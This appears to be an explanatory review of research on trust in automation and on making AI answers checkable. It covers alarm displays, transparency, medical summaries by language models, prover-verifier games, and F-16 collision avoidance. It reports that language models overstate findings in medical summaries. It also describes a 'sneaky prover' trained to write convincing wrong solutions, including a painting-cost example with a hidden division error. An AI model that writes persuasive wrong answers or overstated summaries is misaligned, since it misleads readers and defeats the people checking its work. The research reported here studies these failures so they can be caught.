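| "Possible infection. Of 30 surgical patients with this alarm, 3 had one. Pulse 118, temperature 38.4°C, both rising since 6 a.m. No blood test yet." | The chance for similar patients, the readings and the missing test | How the software combines the readings |

The third display is accurate, but a busy nurse could easily take it to mean that the patient has an 80% chance of infection. To get the right figure, the nurse would have to account for how rare infections are. The fourth display does that calculation and gives the result as a count.

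The fourth display still leads to the wrong treatment. Its average of 25% is above the ward's threshold, so the nurse would give antibiotics at once. The display is accurate, but it omits that the figure for surgical patients is 10%, which calls for a blood test first.

A count also shows how much evidence there is. "3 of 30" is a small sample, while "10%" could come from thousands of patients. If the true infection rate were 20%, a sample of 30 would still have three or fewer infections about 12% of the time. A doctor who sees the count might reasonably treat a patient who looks very ill without waiting for the test.

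Lee and See note that people assess risks differently when they see counts, vivid images or particular cases than when they see percentages without context. Their assessments may not be better, so a hospital should check that a new display that uses counts improves decisions and does not just frighten people.

### Raw data, layers and operating limits

The last display puts raw readings beside the alarm so the nurse can compare the two. Lee and See describe a study from 2000 in which pilots used a tool that predicted aircraft movements. Pilots who knew the tool was only partly reliable divided their attention appropriately between its predictions and the raw data. But raw data helps only if operators can interpret it, and the workers in Zuboff's paper mills had plenty of numbers that meant little to them.

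Polished graphics can also raise trust in a machine without making it any better. In other studies that Lee and See review, realistic images made people trust a target-finding aid more, and pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. But designers can use a display's appearance to convey reliability. In one experiment, the brightness of each source showed how reliable it was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable ones.

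Another method is to show information in layers, with the essentials first and the rest available if the operator opens it. *InfoLossQA* (2024) does something similar for simplified medical abstracts by recovering the lost details as question-and-answer pairs. Busy operators may never open the second layer, so the first should include anything that would change the decision. In the hospital example, the alarm itself should show the count for surgical patients, and the formula behind the score can go in the second layer.

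A display can also show how close a machine is to the limits of what it can handle. Seppelt (2009), in *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, studied this with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. If the system can brake only gently, a driver who sees the braking approach its limit has time to take over, but one who sees only an "on" light may discover the limit when the car fails to slow down enough. Seppelt concluded that continuous visual and auditory feedback is a viable way to calibrate drivers' trust. Unlike an overall reliability figure, such feedback shows drivers when to trust the system.

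Some machines are hard to understand however good the display is. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better, because operators can judge more accurately when to rely on it.

### Showing the plan, the reasoning and the outcome

Human factors researchers call this kind of openness transparency. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes it as making a machine's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects directly observable. Chen, Barnes and colleagues divide it into three levels: the machine's current actions and plans, its reasoning, and the outcome it predicts. For example, drone management software might recommend sending drone B, show that B is the nearest with enough fuel, and predict that it will arrive in nine minutes with a fifth of its fuel left.

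Researchers often test transparency with simulated vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) studied how the transparency of software affected performance, trust and workload when participants used it to direct several kinds of unmanned vehicle. Chen and colleagues report that, across their own simulation experiments, operators consistently performed better as the software became more transparent, and also saw it as more trustworthy.

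Other experiments show a less consistent benefit. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice about which vehicle to send on a mission. Greater transparency helped them use the advice more accurately and increased their trust in it. Time pressure made them less accurate and increased their workload, and transparency did not offset this harm, possibly because people in a hurry don't have time to use the extra information.

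*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that transparency made no difference to accuracy or workload. But it led participants to check the automation less and to stop taking extra time over high-risk decisions. In the experiment, this saved time without making decisions worse. With a less reliable machine, the same drop in checking could let more errors through.

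Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from a meta-analysis of ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average. Some displays could still help a lot even if others do nothing, because an average can mask these differences. Some other reviews have linked transparency to more accurate use of automation, without longer decision times or a heavier workload.

### Do explanations inform people or persuade them?

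Results may vary because operators can check some of what a machine reveals but must take the rest on trust. In the drone example, they can look up drone B's fuel level but may have no way to check the predicted arrival time. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that an AI explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer.

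In their main example, an AI has to work out whether there is a way through a maze. If it only answers "yes", a person must either solve the maze or accept the answer on trust. If it also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes much less time than solving the maze. But a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove the answer wrong, because there may be another way through.

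Most explanations in experiments show which words or figures most influenced the AI's answer, such as the number of previous arrests in a prediction that someone will reoffend. This may help an engineer find a fault in the AI, but it does not let an operator check whether the prediction about a particular person is right.

Fok and Weld list 29 published results and note whether a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. The team did better in all five cases where the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. It did no better in 21 of the 24 cases where the explanation did not allow this. In the other three, the team did better, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

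The pattern fits the theory perfectly, but Fok and Weld sorted these studies after the results appeared, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The five successes also involved mazes, trivia and questions with set answers. Many real decisions concern the future or a matter of judgement, and no explanation can make those easy to verify.

An explanation that people cannot check may still persuade them. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people trusted an AI's advice more when it came with an explanation, in one study regardless of how good the explanation was. People who see an explanation before forming their own view may also stay too close to the AI's answer.

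A persuasive explanation can look like an improvement in an experiment. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and an operator alone gets 75. If the explanation persuades the operator to accept every answer, the score rises to 90. If the AI later gets only 60 of 100 unfamiliar cases right, and the operator alone would still get 75, the same explanation lowers the score to 60.

An explanation that let the operator spot every wrong answer would help with both the better AI and the worse one. If the operator redid those cases and got three-quarters of them right, the average score would be 97.5 with the better AI and 90 with the worse one. Counting under-reliance and over-reliance separately would distinguish these two kinds of explanation.

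### Summaries that claim too much

People who need a plain-language summary often cannot check it against the original. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten language models had written of scientific texts. It checked whether the summaries had broadened the original conclusions by dropping the limits on who or what a finding covered, restating a past result as a present-tense fact, or turning a description into a recommendation.

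One of the original texts concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, summarised the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, although the original conclusion did not mention safety. A doctor who read only the summary would not learn the dose, the length of the trial or that the comparison was with a placebo.

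The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of the models' summaries of them, contained at least one of these broad conclusions. For the second column of figures, the prompt included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
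| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but did not test this. They also compared the models with experts who summarise medical articles for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion that the experts' summaries had.

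A broad conclusion can still be correct if other studies support it. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether a summary matched its source, not whether the broader claim was true. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. Their results are therefore better evidence of what to look for in a summary than of how often current models make these mistakes.

### Do readers understand more, and what errors reach them?

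Simplified text can improve understanding. Guidroz and colleagues randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini model, or both, and asked them questions about what they had read. People who read the simplified texts got 48.2% of the answers right, compared with 44.3% for the originals. On biomedical articles, the gain was 14.6 percentage points. Overall, people still did better with the simplified texts when they could not look back at them.

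*A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025) alternately assigned 200 cancer patients to receive either a standard CT scan report or one simplified by Llama 3.3. The median reading time fell from 7 minutes to 2 with the simplified reports, and patients reported much better comprehension. But radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. They rated the factual errors as severe in 4% of the simplified reports and the omissions as severe in 4%.

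Wider evidence supports this, though estimates of serious errors differ. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies. On a five-point scale, readers rated their understanding at 2.16 for the original reports and 4.04 for the simplified ones. The error rate was 7.2% overall and 0.9% for clinically significant errors, although only two studies provided the second figure. If a hospital sent out 1,000 simplified reports a week, a 0.9% rate would mean nine patients with a significant error, while a 4% rate would mean 40.

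In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, only 26% of patients were confident that they understood the original reports, but 98% were confident that they understood the summaries. These ratings show how well patients thought they understood, not how well they would have done in a test. Radiologists judged that 83% of the summaries represented the findings very well or extremely well, so some patients may have been confident about a summary that represented the findings less well.

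Readers' ratings of a summary sometimes don't match how well they understand it. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 150 online workers read summaries of medical research. The workers rated AI summaries about as highly as human ones, but answered fewer questions correctly after reading the AI summaries. By contrast, the 250 participants in a study by Markowitz understood AI summaries better than human ones, according to PsyPost's *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists*. The studies used different texts, so the quality of the human writing may explain some of the disagreement.

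Tailoring a summary to its reader may help, but it can also add errors. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read expert-written summaries of some studies. For other studies, these readers first asked a chatbot questions, and it then wrote summaries tailored to them. Comprehension scores were higher with the tailored summaries for 27 readers and lower for 13. Everyone read the expert summaries first, and the two kinds differed in length and style, so tailoring may not be the only cause of the differences in scores. The readers' ratings of the summaries did not predict how well they understood them.

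In a separate test, Chan and colleagues gave models a profile of the reader. For GPT-5.2, the share of simplified claims that the source supported fell from 97.6% to 95.2%, and the share of added explanations that an automated check could confirm fell from 64.2% to 50.9%. The check used only five short extracts from medical papers for each claim, so many of the unconfirmed explanations may have been correct. But the added explanations are the hardest part for a reader to check because they are not in the original text.

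Simplification can also remove doubt that a specialist expressed on purpose. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* warns that simplified reports may not convey diagnostic uncertainty adequately. If "may be a cyst" becomes "is a cyst", the patient may see no need for a second scan.

### Which safeguards worked?

Peters and Chin-Yee found that language models overgeneralised less at a lower temperature, a setting that controls how much their output varies. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. The choice of model also mattered, since the conclusions of the Claude models were not significantly broader than those in the original abstracts.

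A low temperature alone does not prevent other errors. Williams (2026, *Faithful by Design*) set it to 0 and told three models to summarise clinical trials using only the trial record. Unsupported claims were still the most serious problem, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (full faithfulness). One person graded these 51 outputs, so the exact score is uncertain. Giving the models related research papers raised an automated faithfulness score by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

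A second model used as a checker may miss the errors that matter here. *Sci2Pol* (2025) found that leading models often labelled partly supported or overstated claims as fully supported. Guidroz and colleagues used Gemini to score the accuracy of simplified texts while they refined their prompt over 824 rounds. Readers of the simplified texts understood more, but the trial did not test texts made without this scoring, so it does not show how much the scores helped.

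Expert review has clearer support, because radiologists in the cancer trial found serious errors that patients would have had little chance of noticing. But it takes time, and experts can miss errors too. A hospital could estimate how many they miss by having a second radiologist independently check a sample.

Peters and Chin-Yee also propose that developers make models report study results in the past tense, but they did not test this. A fixed form might work better, with separate fields for the participants, dose, comparison, study length and remaining uncertainty. In the dulaglutide summary, four of those five fields would have been empty, so a doctor could have seen at a glance what was missing.

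## Can answers be made easy to check without becoming less accurate?

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 might divide it by each prime in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd try. Someone who is told that 8,051 = 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication, without knowing who found the factors or how. Even a machine with a terrible record would be useful here, as long as it sometimes found the answer.

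Most machine answers do not come with such a check. A language model's working can be so long or strange that following it takes more time than solving the problem. By the break-even rule, the model is then useless to a careful operator. Developers can train a model to write solutions that are easier to check, but the best-known attempt made the model less accurate. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) called ease of checking legibility and the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

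### Completeness and soundness

Researchers describe checking in terms of a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which judges them. The check is complete if the verifier accepts the prover's correct solutions. It is sound if the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including any written to deceive it.

In symbols, x is a problem and z is a proposed solution. The function correct(x, z) is 1 if z ends with the right answer and 0 if it does not. The prover's own solution is π(x), and v(x, z) is the verifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that z is right. For every problem x and every solution z:

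Completeness: if correct(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1

Soundness: if correct(x, z) = 0, then v(x, z) = 0

This version comes from *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness also requires the prover to be right every time. Their definition of soundness is narrower, because it covers only the wrong solutions that a model of the same kind as the prover could write.

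A verifier is complete if it accepts every correct answer and sound if it rejects every wrong one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, by accepting everything or rejecting everything. When the verifier is a human operator, rejecting correct answers is under-reliance and accepting wrong ones is over-reliance. Multiplying two proposed factors of 8,051 is a complete and sound check, because the right pair always gives 8,051 and a wrong pair never does.

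### How a prover-verifier game works

A prover-verifier game trains a prover and a verifier against each other. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed the idea in 2021, and Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied it to school arithmetic problems with known answers. Their prover was a language model from the GPT-4 family, instructed to play one of two roles. The helpful prover tried to write correct solutions, and the sneaky prover tried to write wrong ones that looked correct. The verifier was a much smaller model, which stood in for a human reader less capable than the machine.

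Each round of training had three steps:

1. The researchers trained the verifier on an even mix of right and wrong solutions, taken from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, so that it learned to give right solutions higher scores.
2. They trained the prover against this verifier. The helpful prover earned a reward for right solutions with high scores, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions with high scores.
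3. They stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones, added the new solutions to the verifier's training mix, and began the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The sneaky prover is trained to produce wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. If a neat layout is enough to get a high score, the sneaky prover will lay out its wrong solutions neatly, and in the next round the verifier will need a better way to tell them from correct ones.

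This can fail if the two roles write in different styles. Under one reward scheme, helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect it had learned to recognise which role wrote a solution rather than whether it was correct. They got better results by rewarding the prover mainly for convincing the verifier, and only then for sticking to its role.

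The size of the verifier also mattered. Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions were poor. When the two were the same size, the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to follow. These limits are rough because the researchers had not tuned every setting. Still, they suggest that a model learns to write for a particular reader, so a solution that suits an expert may not suit a beginner.

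### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues first trained the prover solely to produce correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

They then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. People were less accurate and slower with solutions from the model trained only for correct answers than with those from the original model. With the helpful prover, they became more accurate and faster from round to round. By the end, it solved many more problems than the original model and people could judge its solutions about as well, so the game had preserved legibility but not improved it.

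Surprisingly, writing for a small model also seemed to help human readers, even though nobody had trained the prover to please them.

The same training also produced a sneaky prover that is skilled at writing convincing wrong solutions. In one of its later solutions, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet of rooms. Each gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each person $100. The division should give 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. Every other step is right, so a hurried reader would have to redo the division to notice the error. People got worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on, but this result comes from a pilot test with 10 people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

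The prover trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for right answers. Whether legibility is worth the loss of 20 percentage points depends on how well the operator can check. Suppose an operator solves 75% of such problems alone. If they can't follow the more accurate model's working and so accept everything, they end up with 80 right answers in 100. With the legible prover, they end up with 90 (60 + 30) if they spot all 40 wrong answers and redo them, but only 75 if they spot half. The legible prover is the better choice only if the operator spots more than two-thirds of its mistakes, and even then the operator has to redo a lot of work.

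### One model to solve and another to translate

The loss of accuracy may come from using the same text both to work out an answer and to explain it. A language model usually works better when it writes out its reasoning, and Kirchner and colleagues had made the model write this reasoning for a reader. They suggested letting one model reason without that constraint and training a second to turn the result into something a person could check. Kim and Lee built such a system.

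Their solver was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an older model from Meta. They trained it with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, then left it unchanged. It wrote 16 solutions to each training problem.

The translator started as another copy of Llama 2 and received the problem and the solver's rough working. In its faithful role, it had to rewrite the working as clear steps and keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it had to argue for a wrong answer. The researchers told the sneaky translator the right answer so that it would not have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

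The verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. It learned from 8,000 problems, and the solver and translator learned from another 8,000. Training took eight rounds, and the translator and verifier restarted from their original state in each round. The verifier trained on translations from every round so far, with each round counting twice as much as the one before.

The translator made four attempts for each problem and role, and the verifier scored them. The researchers rescaled the four scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rescaled score is v′ in the table.

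| Translation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Faithful role, but changes the solver's answer | −2 |
| Sneaky role, but gives the right answer | −2 |
| Keeps to its role, with a score at or below average | −2 |
| Sneaky role, with a wrong answer and an above-average score | v′ |
| Faithful role, with an above-average score, when the solver was right | v′ |
| Faithful role, with an above-average score, when the solver was wrong | −v′ |

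The last row penalises the faithful translator for making the solver's mistakes look convincing, but the penalty is weak. With four attempts, v′ cannot exceed about 1.7, so the translator loses less for even the most convincing version of a wrong solution than for an unconvincing one, which gets −2. The translator therefore has little reason to make a mistake stand out.

### What the theorem proves

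Kim and Lee prove that their game's equilibria are the outcomes it is meant to produce. They treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the others respond to it. The verifier moves first, and both translators then do whatever earns them the most. The game is at equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its strategy, exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the check is both complete and sound.

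The main part of the proof shows that an equilibrium must have all three properties. A verifier that judges everything correctly would make no errors, so the verifier at equilibrium must also make no errors on the translations it sees.

- If it doubted a right translation, that would be an error, so the check must be complete.
- If some wrong solution could get a score above zero, the sneaky translator would gain by writing it, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The check must therefore be sound.
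- If the faithful translator changed an answer, it would gain by changing it back, because the game always pays more for keeping to the role.

The theorem does not guarantee that a weaker reader could follow the translations, because it puts no limit on what the verifier can do. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would only have to compare final answers, so its checks would be complete and sound even if the translations were gibberish. In practice, whether a weaker reader can follow them depends on using a small verifier, which is not perfect.

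The theorem also describes the game's equilibrium without showing that training will reach it. Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar result for their own game. They noted that real language models do not exactly meet the result's assumptions and that training may not find the equilibrium.

### Did the translator avoid the tax?

Kim and Lee tested their models on 1,024 new school arithmetic problems.

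| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in a prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and translation lowered the test score by only one problem. By this measure, making answers easy to check no longer caused a meaningful loss of accuracy.

The comparison with the single-model game probably exaggerates the gain. Kim and Lee had to rebuild that game with smaller models and a different training method, and they stopped it at the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. The gap in their version was about 35 points, compared with 20 in the original experiment. Their single model also could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may be another main cause of the tax.

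The 99.8% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the translator was given the solver's final answer and told to end with it, so it only had to copy a number. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, but they report that translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

One of their examples shows why that may not be enough. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. The solver works out 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and gets 168. In the eighth round, the faithful and sneaky translators both give the 42 and the 126, but the faithful one answers 168 and the sneaky one answers 126. The faithful solution leaves out the addition, which is the only step that shows which answer is right.

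A reader can easily do that addition, but the step missing from a longer argument could be the hardest one. The example also shows that counting final answers is a poor test of a translation. A better test would give people either the solver's working or the translation and compare how often and how quickly they spotted wrong answers. This matters especially here because 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and a faithful translator repeats them in a tidier form.

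An operator may not mind if the translation differs from how the solver reached its answer, because any valid argument for the answer shows that it is right. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability, which is about how a model reasoned, whether or not it was right. An engineer who wants to know why the solver keeps making a certain mistake needs the solver's original reasoning.

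Both experiments are also small by current standards. They used school arithmetic problems and models that are now old, and a method that works on such problems may not work for a legal opinion or a large program.

### Machine results that people could check

In 2026, AI produced some results that people could trust without trusting the AI. One concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used way to secure data. The US standards agency NIST published a set of curves in 2000, each derived from a seed, a string of 20 bytes. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected it had chosen them to create weak curves it could break. According to the best available story, Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke sentence, perhaps one asking for a raise,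 and had later forgotten the wording.

Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude where the seeds came from, without mentioning the theory that they came from sentences, and it found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which someone had started with the time on the computer's clock.

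Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own program to check it. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, lists the settings, so anyone can repeat the test. For the curve called P-256, the steps are:

1. Start drand48 with the number 871,696,354, which is how computers record 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
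2. Take its output 20 bytes at a time, and treat each group as a possible seed.
3. Compare the 1,842nd group with the published seed. They are identical.

A chance match is practically impossible. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Trying 8,000 groups of bytes for each second gives about 500 billion candidates, and the chance that any of them would match a given 20-byte seed by luck is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Valsorda reproduced the seeds of all five of NIST's main curves this way.

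After the check, Valsorda still had no good explanation for why about half of the seeds that met the known requirements never appeared in the standard. In theory, the NSA could have been choosing among them. He calculated that even if it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable seeds, it would have had about 30 bits of freedom, or a billion options. The only attack anyone had described in detail needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many options. He now recommends these curves over a popular rival design.

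The other result was a proof. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the standard method takes about n^2 steps. Despite decades of work, nobody had found a method with a lower exponent, and many computer scientists assumed that none existed. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps and credits Claude with discovering it.

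Nobody could have confirmed this by timing a program. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n², and the new method's overheads could easily hide that difference. The claim also covers lists of every length, so it needs a proof.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success, checked the proof by working through the algorithm. They simplified and strengthened it, and took full responsibility for the paper. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it, so it matters little that the same AI found the algorithm and wrote the formal proof. Readers still have to trust Lean and confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper.

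The structure of the argument also saved work. Computer scientists had already proved that a fast method for one problem about triangles in networks would give fast methods for 3SUM and many other problems. They had mostly used these proofs as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. After Claude found a fast method for a version of the triangle problem, Alman and Vassilevska Williams could reuse the proofs with modest changes, so the main thing left to check was one new algorithm.

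In both cases, finding the answer and checking it were separate jobs, so making the answer checkable did not make it less accurate. A legibility tax, meaning a loss of accuracy, arises when a developer changes how a model solves problems to make its solutions readable. Here, Claude could search in any way, as long as it finished with something that people or programs could test.

### Knowing that a result is right and understanding it

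A person can know that a result is right without understanding it. When Lean accepts a proof, for example, readers learn that the proof is valid, but not which idea makes it work or where else that idea might be useful.

Many mathematicians think this difference is crucial. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In the past, a famous solution usually contained new ideas, and mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying them until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce "true/false" statements faster than anyone can absorb them, and that the ideas inside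 will never be fully developed without people to work on them.

This would be an unusual kind of stall. Nobody would doubt the machine's results, but people would still do little with them.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has changed many times. Mathematicians already rely on arguments too long for any one person to take in, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's results in the same way.

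The 3SUM paper gives each side some support. It shows that experts can understand a machine's discovery and build on it, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams extended the algorithm and used it to solve other problems faster. But it took two specialists to do this for a single result, and a machine could produce many more results than there are specialists to study them.

How much an operator needs to understand depends on what the operator will do next. A programmer who uses P-256 needs to know only that the curve is safe. Someone who wants to adapt a method to a new case, or to notice when it no longer applies, has to know why it works. For example, Valsorda had to understand how the generator produced the two strings of bytes to estimate the NSA's freedom, because a match between them would not have given him that number.

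### Tasks with no cheap check

Many tasks have no check as simple as multiplying two factors to confirm a factorisation. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but find hard to put into words and cannot justify in a way that others can check.

Claims that something is absent are often harder to check than claims that it is present. If a program reports that three numbers in a list add up to zero, it can show them and anyone can do the sum, but it has no such example to show if it reports that no three do. One multiplication shows that 8,051 has factors other than 1 and itself, but confirming by hand that 8,053 has none would take 24 divisions. There are shorter proofs for large primes, and a formal proof can sometimes establish that a program lacks a certain kind of fault. Nobody has such a proof that a contract contains no unwelcome clause,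 so a lawyer still has to read the whole contract.

Other answers depend on facts that nobody has yet. A manager can check a sales forecast only by waiting for the sales. A researcher who doubts a model's prediction about a drug may have to run a trial, which could take longer than making the prediction did. People might also disagree about what makes a building's design good or a criminal sentence fair, and then there may be nothing to check the answer against.

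Developers would also find it hardest to train a legible model for these tasks. In both experiments, the researchers relied on thousands of problems with known answers to correct the verifier when it was wrong. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on such problems would stay legible on others, but they trained on only one set of arithmetic problems and did not test this.

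A piece of work often mixes parts that are easy to check with parts that are not. In a sales forecast, a spreadsheet can quickly recalculate every total, and a colleague can compare last year's figures with the accounts. Neither check would show whether demand will grow by the predicted 8%, and correct arithmetic may make that guess look more reliable than it is.

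## How is trust built up and restored in practice?

When operators cannot check an answer, such as a forecast of next year's sales, they have to judge it mainly by the machine's record. An extreme case is a system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, because it acts too late for anyone to check its decision first. F-16 pilots in the US Air Force still came to trust it, but this took several years.

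### A machine that takes the controls

F-16 pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have blacked out in a hard turn. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) can prevent 98% of them.

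*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, predicts its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and hands control back to the pilot.

Work on the F-16 system began in 1984, but the Air Force did not plan to put it into service until 2014. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation on air safety, treats the delay as a case of human distrust. Its other case is a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed eleven people after the disoriented crew set up the automatic hover in fog at night but engaged it far too late. Distrust probably explains only part of the F-16 delay, though. Niedober and colleagues describe a project that for years was a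 sideline on a test aircraft and ran out of Air Force money in 1996. It gained momentum after the Secretary of Defense ordered the services in 2003 to halve their accidents.

The designers followed three rules, which *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction*, avoiding collisions comes last because pilots turn off an automatic system that constantly interferes, and it then provides no benefit.

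To find out what pilots would count as interference, researchers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The researchers concluded that pilots would find the system a nuisance if it acted more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. The system's errors in mapping, sensing and prediction all had to fit within those 1.5 seconds.

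Earlier work had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but the same distance gives a fast aircraft less time than a slow one. In 1.5 seconds, an aircraft covers about 150 metres at 200 knots and about 390 metres at 500 knots.

Unlike raising an alarm's threshold, waiting improves the evidence with every second. Pilots who are diving on purpose normally pull up before the limit, so an aircraft still heading for the ground at that point is probably in trouble. A warning has to come earlier because the pilot needs time to react, and an unconscious pilot cannot react at all. Pilots give up the final decision, which allows the system to wait and therefore rarely interrupt them.

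Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about a system that automatically pulls an aircraft up to keep it from hitting the ground. They found that the pilots trusted it mainly because of its lack of false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests and its pull-up, which resembled the one they had learned in training. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as a crash approaches, so pilots can see the pull-up coming. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could also use the arrows to fly closer to the ground, relying on the system to save them.

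### Three years with operational pilots

Test pilots know a new system unusually well, so researchers also followed ordinary F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the results.

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
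| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

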